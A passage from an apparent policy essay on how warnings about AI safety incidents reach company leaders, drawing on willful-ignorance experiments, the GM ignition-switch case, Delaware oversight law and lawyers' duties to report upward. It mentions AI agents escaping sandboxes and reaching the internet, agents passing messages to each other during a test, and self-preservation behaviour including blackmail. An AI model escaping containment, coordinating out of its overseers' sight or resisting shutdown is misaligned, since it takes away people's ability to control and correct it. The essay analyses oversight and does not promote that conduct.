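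A developer can fix much of this by writing down who may receive which information. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and the researchers complained in their letter of "fear and unclear rules". They also said that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along during the Hugging Face investigation. That is understandable in an emergency, but it makes it harsh to punish people for misjudging those policies. A usable rule would name the cleared people at each assessor, approve a messaging system that keeps records, and specify that a good-faith report to any of those people is never a confidentiality breach.

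Anthropic has drawn at least one such line. In October it announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Its employees can at least tell in advance what they may say. But the fired researchers were mainly worried about a change in architecture that would make models harder to monitor, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry couldn't give METR the details.

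## How directors and executives learn of problems, or avoid learning

An engineer who reports a sandbox escape still depends on her superiors being willing to hear about it. Leaders who miss a warning nearly always say they didn't know, and outsiders can rarely tell whether those leaders had no way of knowing or preferred not to know. Economists have avoided this problem by running laboratory experiments in which they can observe people turning down information.

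### Experiments on choosing not to know

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, review nearly two decades of research that began with a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang. A participant decides how much money she and an anonymous stranger will receive. Option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5. A coin flip has already settled what the stranger gets:

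- In one version, the stranger gets $1 from A and $5 from B, so the participant's extra dollar costs the stranger four.
- In the other version, the stranger gets $5 from A and $1 from B, so A is better for both of them.

She doesn't know which version she is playing, but she can find out by clicking a button, which costs nothing.

Dana and colleagues found that 44% of participants chose without clicking. Many of them probably cared about the stranger. In a separate group that knew A would hurt the stranger, 74% gave up the dollar and chose B. When participants could avoid finding out, only 37% of those playing the harmful version chose B, according to a comparison in Larson and Capra (2009), *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

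Larson and Capra suspected that some participants were only avoiding an extra click. They gave each participant two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that didn't, so looking took no more effort than not looking. Still, 53% opened the uninformative folder, and the share of fair choices in the harmful version fell from 78% to 22%. The study had only 54 students, half of them in the passive role, but much larger samples show the same pattern.

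*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Given the choice, 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers' article for Scientific American, adds that people who chose to look were seven points more altruistic than those who received the information automatically. People who already mean to behave well are happy to look, so the choice partly separates them from the others.

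### Ignorance as an excuse

The participants were anonymous and nobody could sue them, so they had no outside reason to stay ignorant. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, argue that people do it to keep a good opinion of themselves. When information is free, a person in their model tries to maximize

a × (θW − c) + μ × image

where a is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, W is the benefit to others, c is her cost of helping, and θ is how much she cares about others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her image is what her own behavior leads her to believe about θ, and μ is how much that matters to her.

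This can make her avoid free information, as in the following example with invented numbers. Helping is a loss of 1 to her and a gain of 1.25 to others, but there is only an 80% chance that anyone needs help. Her θ is 0.36. Her self-image is worth 0.56 to her if she looks and then does the right thing, 0.16 if she never looks, and 0 if she knowingly refuses to help.

- If she looks and someone needs help, helping gives her 0.36 × 1.25 − 1 + 0.56 = 0.01. That is slightly better than refusing, so she helps.
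- If she looks and nobody needs help, she keeps her money and her good image, which gives her 0.56.
- On average, looking is worth 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.12, while not looking is worth 0.16.

She doesn't look, because she knows she would feel obliged to help if she did. She can also tell herself, truthfully, that she would have helped if she had known.

If this is right, ignorance should appeal less to people once they have committed to a choice. Grossman and van der Weele tested this in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), an earlier draft of the same article. When participants could find out which version of the game they were playing before they chose, 54% stayed ignorant. When they first had to state what they would do in each version, only 26% did. People who wanted the facts in order to choose well would be more likely to look before committing than after.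 In a second experiment, 12% of one group paid half a euro not to find out, but the group had only about 33 people, so the exact figure means little.

Something similar may happen at a company where executives take great interest in the incident review after a launch but very little in the test logs before it.

But self-image explains only part of the avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the game with 6,421 people and added a version in which all the money went to two other participants. Many decision-makers still didn't look, even though they had no selfishness to hide. They estimate that image concerns account for less than half as much avoidance as earlier comparisons implied. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of trading off one person's interests against another's. The result held when Exley and Kessler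 raised the stakes tenfold, although the top prize was still only $6.

An executive who never opens a safety report may therefore be busy rather than evasive. The difference matters a lot for blaming her afterwards, but less for designing the company, because one change seems to work on both kinds of people. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when participants saw the information unless they declined it. Time pressure made people more likely to stay ignorant. A developer can apply this by sending test results to executives automatically instead of waiting for them to ask. Grossman and Hua warn, though, that small changes in wording can have large effects that nobody understands, and rates of ignorance in the 14 studies they compared ranged from 16% to 73%.

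### Handing the decision to someone else

Executives can also avoid a problem by delegating it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put participants in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, giving everybody five, or unfairly, giving himself and the second player nine each and the other two one each. He could also let the second player decide, although both had the same financial interest. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from anyone.

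First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The share of first players who delegated rose from 17% when punishment was impossible to 56% when it was possible. Delegating was the most profitable choice. When the same people played ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame the delegator more, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

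Suppose an executive lets a project manager decide whether the sandbox is safe enough, and both lose their bonuses if the launch is delayed. If the game is any guide, people will mostly blame the manager if the model escapes, even though the executive could have predicted the manager's decision.

These games show that ordinary people refuse free information and shift blame even when they stand to gain only a dollar or two. They can't show what share of executives do the same, or whether executives would when thousands of people might get hurt. Executives have lawyers, reputations to protect and years to think, and part of their job is to find out what is going wrong. They also have stronger reasons than students in a laboratory to avoid finding out, because what they know may force them to cancel a launch or be used against them in court. It isn't clear which of these differences matters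 more.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) explains how this happened. GM had linked the fault to at least 13 deaths by the time of the report, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, had access to GM's staff and files, but he was also chairman of a law firm that regularly worked for the company.

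His 325-page report covers 11 years of missteps, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Drivers and reviewers complained almost from the start that the cars stalled. GM's engineers made the most damaging mistake early, when they classified stalling as a matter of customer convenience because a driver can still steer a stalled car. They didn't realize that the airbags also lost power.

This label affected how GM handled the problem, because a safety defect has to be fixed, while fixes for inconveniences compete with each other for money. In 2005, GM closed an inquiry into the switch because no solution offered "an acceptable business case". One of the committees that reviewed the problem included engineers from different parts of the car so that, as Valukas explains, they would recognize when a fault in one system affected another. The committee still didn't connect the switch problem to the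 airbags.

Valukas wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), by NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. He found it almost impossible to work out who, if anyone, had made a decision. GM's staff had names for two related habits. In the "GM salute", a person crossed his arms and pointed at the people on either side of him. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out.

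Investigators could have cleared up the confusion years earlier if they had known a few facts. In 2006, the engineer responsible for GM's ignition switch approved a stronger design without changing the part number, so investigators who compared old and new cars thought the switches were identical. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash worked out that the switch had disabled the airbags, and a copy of his report went into GM's files. Insurance Journal reports that GM's safety team at one point tried to reproduce the problem by driving around a company parking lot.

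### Choosing the words and choosing the date

GM also taught its staff to write about problems in a way that made them look smaller. A 2008 training presentation listed words to avoid in documents and told employees to replace "problem" with "issue" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". A company has a fair reason to do this, since a plaintiff's lawyer can quote an engineer's exaggeration out of context for years. But removing alarming words also makes it harder for a manager who reads dozens of memos a week to notice the one that describes a dangerous problem. Some employees said they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

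The words mattered even more because American law gives a carmaker five working days to tell the federal regulator about a defect, counted from when someone has "determined" that it is related to safety. At GM, a committee of executives made that determination. It met about the switch in December 2013 but put off a decision. It decided on a recall on January 31, 2014, and GM notified the regulator on February 7, five working days later.

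By its own reckoning, GM met the deadline, even though more than a decade had passed. But a federal court had held in 1983, in another case against GM, that a manufacturer can't escape the duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion about safety. GM admitted that it had reported too late and paid $35 million, the highest civil penalty available at the time. Nobody could enforce the rule against stalling until the facts came out, and the fine was trivial for GM.

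New York's reasonable-belief trigger for AI incidents should prevent a repeat of the GM case if courts apply it strictly.

### Confusion or avoidance

Valukas mostly blamed confusion. He wrote that "group after group and committee after committee" either did nothing or acted too slowly. *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, in The Vindicator, summarizes his explanation as engineering ignorance and bureaucratic dithering, with no deliberate cover-up. *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, in DBusiness, reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, emphasized that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. The 2005 decision on cost is compatible with that finding only because the engineers didn't think they were dealing with a safety problem.

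The habits he described are closer to avoidance. When staff nod, point at each other, soften their wording and keep no notes, the company never assembles the facts in one place, so nobody has to hide anything. According to Valukas, Barra and other top officials knew few details about the switch before the recall. Each committee could assume that another was dealing with the switch, much as the first player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game could leave the unfair choice to the second. GM dismissed 15 people, including a vice president and a senior lawyer.

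The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought Valukas had let GM's leaders off too lightly. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) called his work a corporate defense against criminal charges and objected that he had left out material showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled cars, which GM itself had sent to the regulator, and had interviewed nobody about the choice of the weaker switch in 2001. The Center campaigns against carmakers, so it was likely to be critical, but an executive who receives a count of 2,004 claims can't credibly say that the company had no information.

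Prosecutors later reached a harsher conclusion about the last two years. GM paid $900 million under a 2015 agreement that let it avoid trial. In the agreement, it admitted that some of its staff had known by about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that the company had concealed this from the regulator. Confusion seems to explain the first years best, but the longer the problem lasted, the more reason people had to avoid being the one to raise it.

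For a frontier developer, the risk lies in how staff first classify a problem. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents leaving each other messages and judged that the test could continue. If a company files an agent's escape under "reward hacking" or "infrastructure issue", later reviewers may treat it as a minor engineering problem and ask what it would cost to fix.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

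GM is a Delaware corporation, as are most large American companies, so Delaware's courts decide what its leaders must do to stay informed. Shareholders enforce these duties through derivative suits, in which they sue directors or executives on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

For a long time, the law required directors to do very little to find wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect, so a board that heard of no problems was safe from liability.

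In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge reviewed the settlement of a suit against the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. But he set a high bar for liability and called a claim that directors had failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

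The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable in either of two situations:

1. They completely failed to set up any system for reporting and control.
2. They set one up but consciously failed to oversee it, so that they didn't hear about problems that needed their attention.

In both, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The directors in *Stone* won, although their bank had paid $50 million after failing to report suspicious transactions.

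Such suits almost always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass such warnings on to the board. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board needed its own way to monitor it.

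A lower Delaware court applied this to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors. Managers told the board about safety when they chose to. The judge refused to dismiss the suit, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

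### Officers must pass warnings up

A Delaware judge extended the duty to corporate officers in the *McDonald's* case (2023). Shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. The judge held that officers must oversee their own areas in good faith and report warning signs upward. They are normally responsible only for their own departments, but they may have to report a sufficiently glaring warning sign elsewhere.

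This is a duty to report, and it is firmer than anything SB 53 or OpenAI's policy imposes on ordinary staff. A head of research who learns that agents keep escaping and deliberately withholds that from the board could be personally liable. The duty wouldn't cover the engineer who reads the log, or probably her manager, because neither is an officer. Liability also requires bad faith, so a head of research who honestly thought the escapes were harmless wouldn't be liable.

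The executives at OpenAI who received emails about weak monitoring may be a borderline case. If they knew monitoring was a serious weakness and chose not to mention it to the board, a shareholder could argue that they breached this duty. The executives could answer that they had weighed the complaint and disagreed with it, which is a business judgment. The published accounts don't show what the board heard.

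### Whether bad faith rewards ignorance

A standard based on bad faith can give directors a reason to stay uninformed, because they can't consciously ignore a warning they never received. Since *Marchand*, having no reporting system is itself a breach, which reduces that incentive but doesn't address boards whose systems work badly.

GM's shareholders sued the directors over the ignition switch, and a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2015. He reasoned that GM had committees and procedures for reporting risk, and that the shareholders were complaining that it should have had better ones. Directors who oversee a badly run company poorly have not necessarily acted in bad faith. The decision came before *Marchand*, but a 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to get into government networks, was also dismissed. The board had assigned cybersecurity to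 committees, yet heard no report on it for more than two years. The judge called this poor oversight but not bad faith.

| What the board had | Example | What happened to the suit against directors |
|---|---|---|
| No regular way of hearing about the central safety risk | Blue Bell, Boeing | Went ahead, then settled |
| Committees and procedures that never delivered the warning | GM | Dismissed |
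| Committees that went quiet for two years | SolarWinds | Dismissed |
| Warnings that arrived, and an honest response | McDonald's directors | Dismissed |

The law therefore gives boards a reason to have a system, but they still have much of their incentive to keep it weak. A board that wants protection with the least effort can create a committee, put safety on its agenda every quarter and avoid looking closely at what it reports.

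The last row shows that the incentive to avoid learning of problems is weaker than it sounds. The McDonald's directors learned about the harassment, took steps against it and won in court. Delaware law holds directors liable if they know of a problem and deliberately do nothing, so a board that intends to act on bad news has little reason to avoid hearing it. But a board that suspects it would launch despite bad news has a reason to keep the committee inactive.

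Directors' liability also depends on whether AI safety is treated as a legal obligation or a business risk. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks. In 2009, one dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's subprime mortgage losses. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases were different because regulators had made food and aircraft safety legal obligations. The SolarWinds judge relied partly on this distinction, since the company had not broken any cybersecurity law. SB 53 probably moves frontier developers closer to Boeing's position, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now violates a statute.

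### Who hears about safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but they also have the ordinary duties of oversight. A court could easily find that model safety is mission critical for a company that makes almost nothing but models.

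OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. Its chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend the board's meetings and see the safety information the board receives. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Below the committee, the staff-level Safety Advisory Group reviews tests for the most severe risks and makes recommendations to executives.

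On paper this is far more than Blue Bell or Boeing had, so a shareholder who claimed that OpenAI had no board-level system for safety would almost certainly lose. It is less clear whether the system brought the committee any information in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote that its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July. If they didn't, the committee very likely didn't either, which would put OpenAI in the same row of the table as GM.

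Anthropic relies more on one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the version of its scaling policy that lets staff report noncompliance anonymously, it promised that this officer would regularly update the board on substantial cases and overall trends, and that complaints about the officer could go to a director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. Directors may therefore worry less about delaying a launch, but they still might not hear about a case if the officer doesn't consider it substantial.

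### What a regular summary does

SB 53 requires a quarterly summary for officers and directors, so a director no longer has to ask an awkward question to get the information. This is like the version of the experiment in which people see the information unless they decline it.

In a lawsuit, the summary helps the company by showing that a reporting system exists, which defeats the claim that won in *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case. It also helps shareholders, because it records each warning with a date. A director who received three summaries about escaping agents and never raised the subject could face a claim that she knowingly ignored it. Shareholders usually build these cases from board minutes and papers, and in *Marchand* some of their best evidence was years of minutes that didn't mention food safety.

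How much directors learn about safety problems depends heavily on who writes the summary they receive. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. If a quarterly summary reads "41 sandbox anomalies, 39 closed, 2 under review", directors learn almost nothing but are well protected. If it reads "An agent reached the internet twice, and we don't know how", they have to act. A developer can keep directors better informed by giving them the original reports along with the summary, or by letting safety staff present unresolved cases without their managers in the room.

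Quarterly summaries are also slow. OpenAI's team saw agents on the internet on May 26, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak. A summary issued every 91 days would have had about a 50% chance of coming out in that period, and about a 15% chance of coming out between the June 27 alert and the peak. Even then, it would have mentioned the event only if someone had thought it worth including. A board can use summaries to notice patterns and change budgets, but someone with the power to stop a test has to hear about an escape the same day.

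Shareholders have few chances to test any of this in court. No derivative suit against directors or officers over the Hugging Face attack seems to have become public in 2026. Both companies were still private for most of the year, and their large investors can complain to management directly and would lose money from a public fight. In a private company, shareholders must also hold at least 2% of the shares to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public benefit. If the company were worth $500 billion, that stake would be worth $10 billion. An ordinary oversight claim doesn't need such a large stake, so shareholders would probably have more chances to sue soon after a stock market listing, when anyone could buy a share. Until then, OpenAI's directors have more to fear from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the foundation and can ask what its safety committee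 knew.

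## Lawyers inside the company: duties to escalate and effects on investigation

An engineer at a frontier developer can often keep quiet about a problem without breaking any law, but the company's lawyers sometimes can't. American lawyers must report certain matters above the managers they work with, to the board if necessary, or risk professional discipline. They also influence how much the company writes down when it investigates itself, because involving a lawyer can keep the results out of court.

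If the engineer tells one of her company's lawyers that her AI agent fetched a web page from inside a sealed test, three sets of rules could determine what the lawyer has to do next.

### The model rule and California's version

The American Bar Association is a private body, and its model rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) treats the organization as the lawyer's client, rather than the executives who give him instructions. He has to act when:

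- he knows that someone at the company is doing something, planning it or refusing to act, in a matter related to his work
- the conduct breaks a legal obligation to the company, or breaks a law in a way that could make the company responsible
- it is likely to injure the company substantially

The lawyer must then refer the matter to a higher authority in the company, and to the board if it is serious enough, unless he reasonably believes the company's interests don't require it.

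If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, and the company's lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, he may tell outsiders as much as is necessary to prevent the injury. This permission doesn't cover what a lawyer learns while investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending it. The exception makes some sense, since a company would hesitate to hire an investigator who could take his findings to a newspaper.

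OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so many of their lawyers probably answer to the State Bar of California. Its *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) set out the same escalation path to the board but differ in two ways.

The duty is stricter in one way, because it covers a California lawyer who doesn't know that the conduct is illegal or harmful but reasonably should. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations* stresses, however, that the duty starts only when he actually knows about the conduct. An executive who wants to keep the lawyer from escalating therefore has a reason to withhold facts from him.

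The other difference is that a California lawyer can't take the matter outside the company. If the board insists on breaking the law, he can keep arguing and eventually resign. A narrow exception allows him to tell outsiders, but doesn't require him to, if this would prevent a criminal act that he reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. An AI agent's escape fits this exception poorly, because a criminal act normally requires a person to commit it.

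California's duty is fairly new. An older rule let lawyers report upward but didn't require it, according to Hinshaw's *Joanna Storey Authors BASF Blog Post* (2020). Storey, a lawyer at the firm, thinks an instruction to "bury the evidence" would probably trigger the new duty.

### The SEC's Part 205

In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted rules for lawyers known as Part 205. The SEC's *Final Rule* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had ordered the agency to make lawyers report serious violations "up-the-ladder" within the company. The rules apply to lawyers who deal with the SEC on a company's behalf or advise on documents that the company will file with it.

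Under the SEC (2012) text, a lawyer must report "credible evidence" of a material violation, meaning evidence strong enough that it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. This double negative gives lawyers some discretion. If three out of ten careful lawyers reading the same memo could reasonably conclude that nobody broke the law, the company's lawyer may have no duty to report it.

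If the evidence is strong enough, the matter moves upward as follows:

1. The lawyer reports it immediately to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer makes whatever inquiry he reasonably thinks appropriate. If he finds no violation, he has to tell the lawyer why. Otherwise he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly.
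3. If the lawyer doesn't reasonably believe that an appropriate response has come within a reasonable time, he goes to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. He can skip the first step if he reasonably thinks it would be futile.
4. If he still isn't satisfied, he explains why to the people he reported to.

A junior lawyer can hand this job to his supervisor, who becomes responsible for the reporting under a separate provision from the SEC (2003).

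The second step matters because it combines a duty to report with a duty to investigate, which SB 53 and OpenAI's policy don't do for ordinary staff. The chief legal officer must look into the report but decides how thorough the inquiry should be. A company can also give an "appropriate response" by having another lawyer review the evidence and advise that the company has a colorable (at least plausible) defense.

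Companies can set up an alternative in advance, a "qualified legal compliance committee". It must include a member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who don't work for the company. A lawyer who reports to this committee has done his duty and needn't judge the company's response. The committee decides whether to investigate, recommends a response, and can notify the SEC if the company fails in any material respect to carry it out. This option is attractive to a nervous lawyer, and it gets the evidence to directors without going through the executives who may be responsible.

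The SEC's original proposal, in November 2002, was stricter. Outside lawyers who got no appropriate response to an ongoing violation likely to hurt the company or investors would have had to resign from the work, tell the SEC that they had done so for professional reasons, and disown any misleading filing they had helped to prepare. Lawyers objected that this "noisy withdrawal" would turn them into informants. The SEC then suggested that the company report the resignation instead. It adopted neither version, but it did permit lawyers to disclose some violations to the SEC.

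| Rule | What starts the duty | Kind of problem | Highest internal step | Telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA model rule | Knowing of the conduct and the violation | Illegality likely to injure the company substantially | Board | Permitted in narrow cases |
| California's rule | Knowing of the conduct, if the lawyer should see that it is illegal and harmful | The same | Board | Forbidden, apart from a life-saving exception |
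| Part 205 | Credible evidence | Material violation of securities law, fiduciary duty or similar law | Audit committee or board | Permitted to the SEC in narrow cases |

### Why a dangerous model may not count

All three rules cover breaches of legal duties, and an agent may leave its sandbox without anyone breaching one. If the engineer's lawyer concludes that nobody broke the law, he has no duty to tell anyone, even if the log alarms him. California's commentary says a lawyer shouldn't make the company's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk". He may still raise an important matter with the board if he reasonably believes that doing so is in the company's interest. So when a safety risk involves no breach of the law, the lawyer is in much the same position as the engineer: he may report it but doesn't have to.

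SB 53 has narrowed this gap by making large developers' published safety frameworks binding, so a lawyer who knows that staff skipped a promised test may have to report it to a higher authority in the company. Part 205 also covers breaches of fiduciary duty, which could include an officer's bad-faith failure to pass warnings to the board.

But the violation must also be "material", or serious for the company or its investors. FindLaw's *SEC Implements Attorney Conduct Rules* notes that Part 205 doesn't define the word, and that the SEC relied on its established meaning in securities law. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would cost it less than 0.0001% of its value. A lawyer would have to point to a larger harm to the company, such as a lawsuit or a delayed release, even though most of the danger may be to people outside it.

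### Which developers Part 205 reaches

Part 205 applies to Anthropic. The company filed its public registration statement on October 26, 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The filing was enough to make Anthropic an issuer, because the SEC's definition includes a company with a pending registration statement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that its shares started trading on November 19. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so a lawyer who took a matter to the full board would be taking it to directors whom shareholders, for the most part, hadn't chosen.

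OpenAI is probably still outside the rules. Part 205 covers a company that "files or has filed" a registration statement. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), but the SEC's staff generally treat a confidential draft as submitted for review and not yet filed. The definition doesn't mention drafts, so there is some doubt. Sam Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November he said that OpenAI still plans to go public eventually (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

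Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all have listed shares. OpenAI may therefore be the only one of the five best-known American developers whose lawyers don't have this duty.

Even at a listed company, a lawyer who only advises on sandbox tests may never deal with the SEC, while one who checks the safety warnings in the company's filings does. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its models could show behavior resembling self-preservation, including blackmail in some circumstances, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. If a filing described a model's escape as a possibility, and a lawyer working on the filing learned that one had already happened, he might have credible evidence of a securities violation.

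In 2018, Google found that a bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' claims go ahead in 2021, because a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The investors alleged that the warning had reached the chief executive. If so, a duty to escalate would have added nothing.

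### How privilege can help an inquiry

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if it was seeking legal advice. A related doctrine protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. The engineer's message asking a lawyer whether the company must report the escape is probably privileged, but the log isn't, and attaching it to the message doesn't make it privileged.

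The Supreme Court explained how attorney-client privilege helps internal investigations in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A drug company suspected that its staff had paid foreign officials, and its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire. The Court held that the privilege protected their answers, reasoning that a lawyer needs to hear from the employees who know the facts. Without that protection, a company would take a bigger legal risk by asking.

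In the earlier sandbox example, privilege would make finding a gap less risky for the company, because in a lawsuit it would have to disclose less of what the search produced. Privilege could also help the engineer who fears that she left a port open, if she would confide in a lawyer but not in a manager. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can give prosecutors what she told the lawyer and dismiss her.

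Privilege can also make it harder to warn outsiders. California's general whistleblower provision doesn't protect an employee whom the company punishes for breaching privilege, so once lawyers run the inquiry, she may have fewer documents she can safely show to the state.

### How privilege can thin out the record

To keep an investigation privileged, a company has to show that the investigation's purpose was to get legal advice. That is hard to show for safety work, which engineers mostly do to find and fix faults.

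After a hacker stole Capital One customers' data in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to write a report. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it. The bank had already retained Mandiant for such work and would have wanted a report anyway. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A cautious lawyer would share the next report with fewer people, even though those 50 employees may have been the people who could use it.

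Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, looked at how widespread this caution has become. They conducted more than sixty interviews with people who respond to data breaches. According to Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, these included companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. The interviews revealed that lawyers often:

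- tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses
- restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff
- insist on hiring a firm that doesn't already know the client's network
- limit who can see the findings, or ask for no written report at all

The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that lawyers also shape continuing risk assessments, before anything has gone wrong, to avoid leaving a paper trail that a court could find.

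These interviews can't show how often each practice occurs or how many later breaches it caused, and security staff may exaggerate their complaints about lawyers. But the study covers several professions, and its findings match the incentive that the Capital One decision created. The findings apply fairly well to AI developers, since tracing an escaped agent through a network is similar to investigating an ordinary breach. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack is some counterevidence, since it shows that a company under legal threat can still decide to record and publish a great deal.

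Privilege also protects developers least when they look for faults before a disaster, which is when they need it most. An inquiry after an attack has an obvious connection to lawsuits, but routine monitoring usually has none, so a court is likely to treat the monitoring results as ordinary business records.

### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on how virtual reality affected children. They and other staff alleged that lawyers had begun screening, editing and sometimes vetoing such research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Meta's internal studies in 2021. Meta called the claims nonsense and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never banned research on young people and had approved nearly 180 studies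 at its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety.

The District of Columbia sued Meta for allegedly misleading the public about harm to young users, and sought messages between the company's lawyers and researchers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that privilege didn't protect certain documents. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. She found that a lawyer had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of their work to reduce Meta's liability.

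Meta replied that the discussions were routine and appropriate and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. The court decided which documents the District could read, but did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

Meta's count of approved studies weakens the claim that it stopped investigating, but it doesn't show whether lawyers removed the questions most likely to produce damaging answers before the studies went ahead. A frontier developer could limit its safety tests in the same way just as easily. For example, it could let an evaluator measure how often an agent completes its task but not how often it tries to leave the sandbox, and the evaluator would still produce a report.

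### Google's deleted chats

The Justice Department, which sued Google over its search business, said that the company's "Communicate with Care" training taught employees to copy a lawyer into sensitive emails and ask for advice, whether or not they needed any. The lawyers often didn't reply. Google also set many internal chats to disappear after 24 hours, and let employees who were legally required to preserve evidence decide which chats to save.

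Three federal judges criticized these practices:

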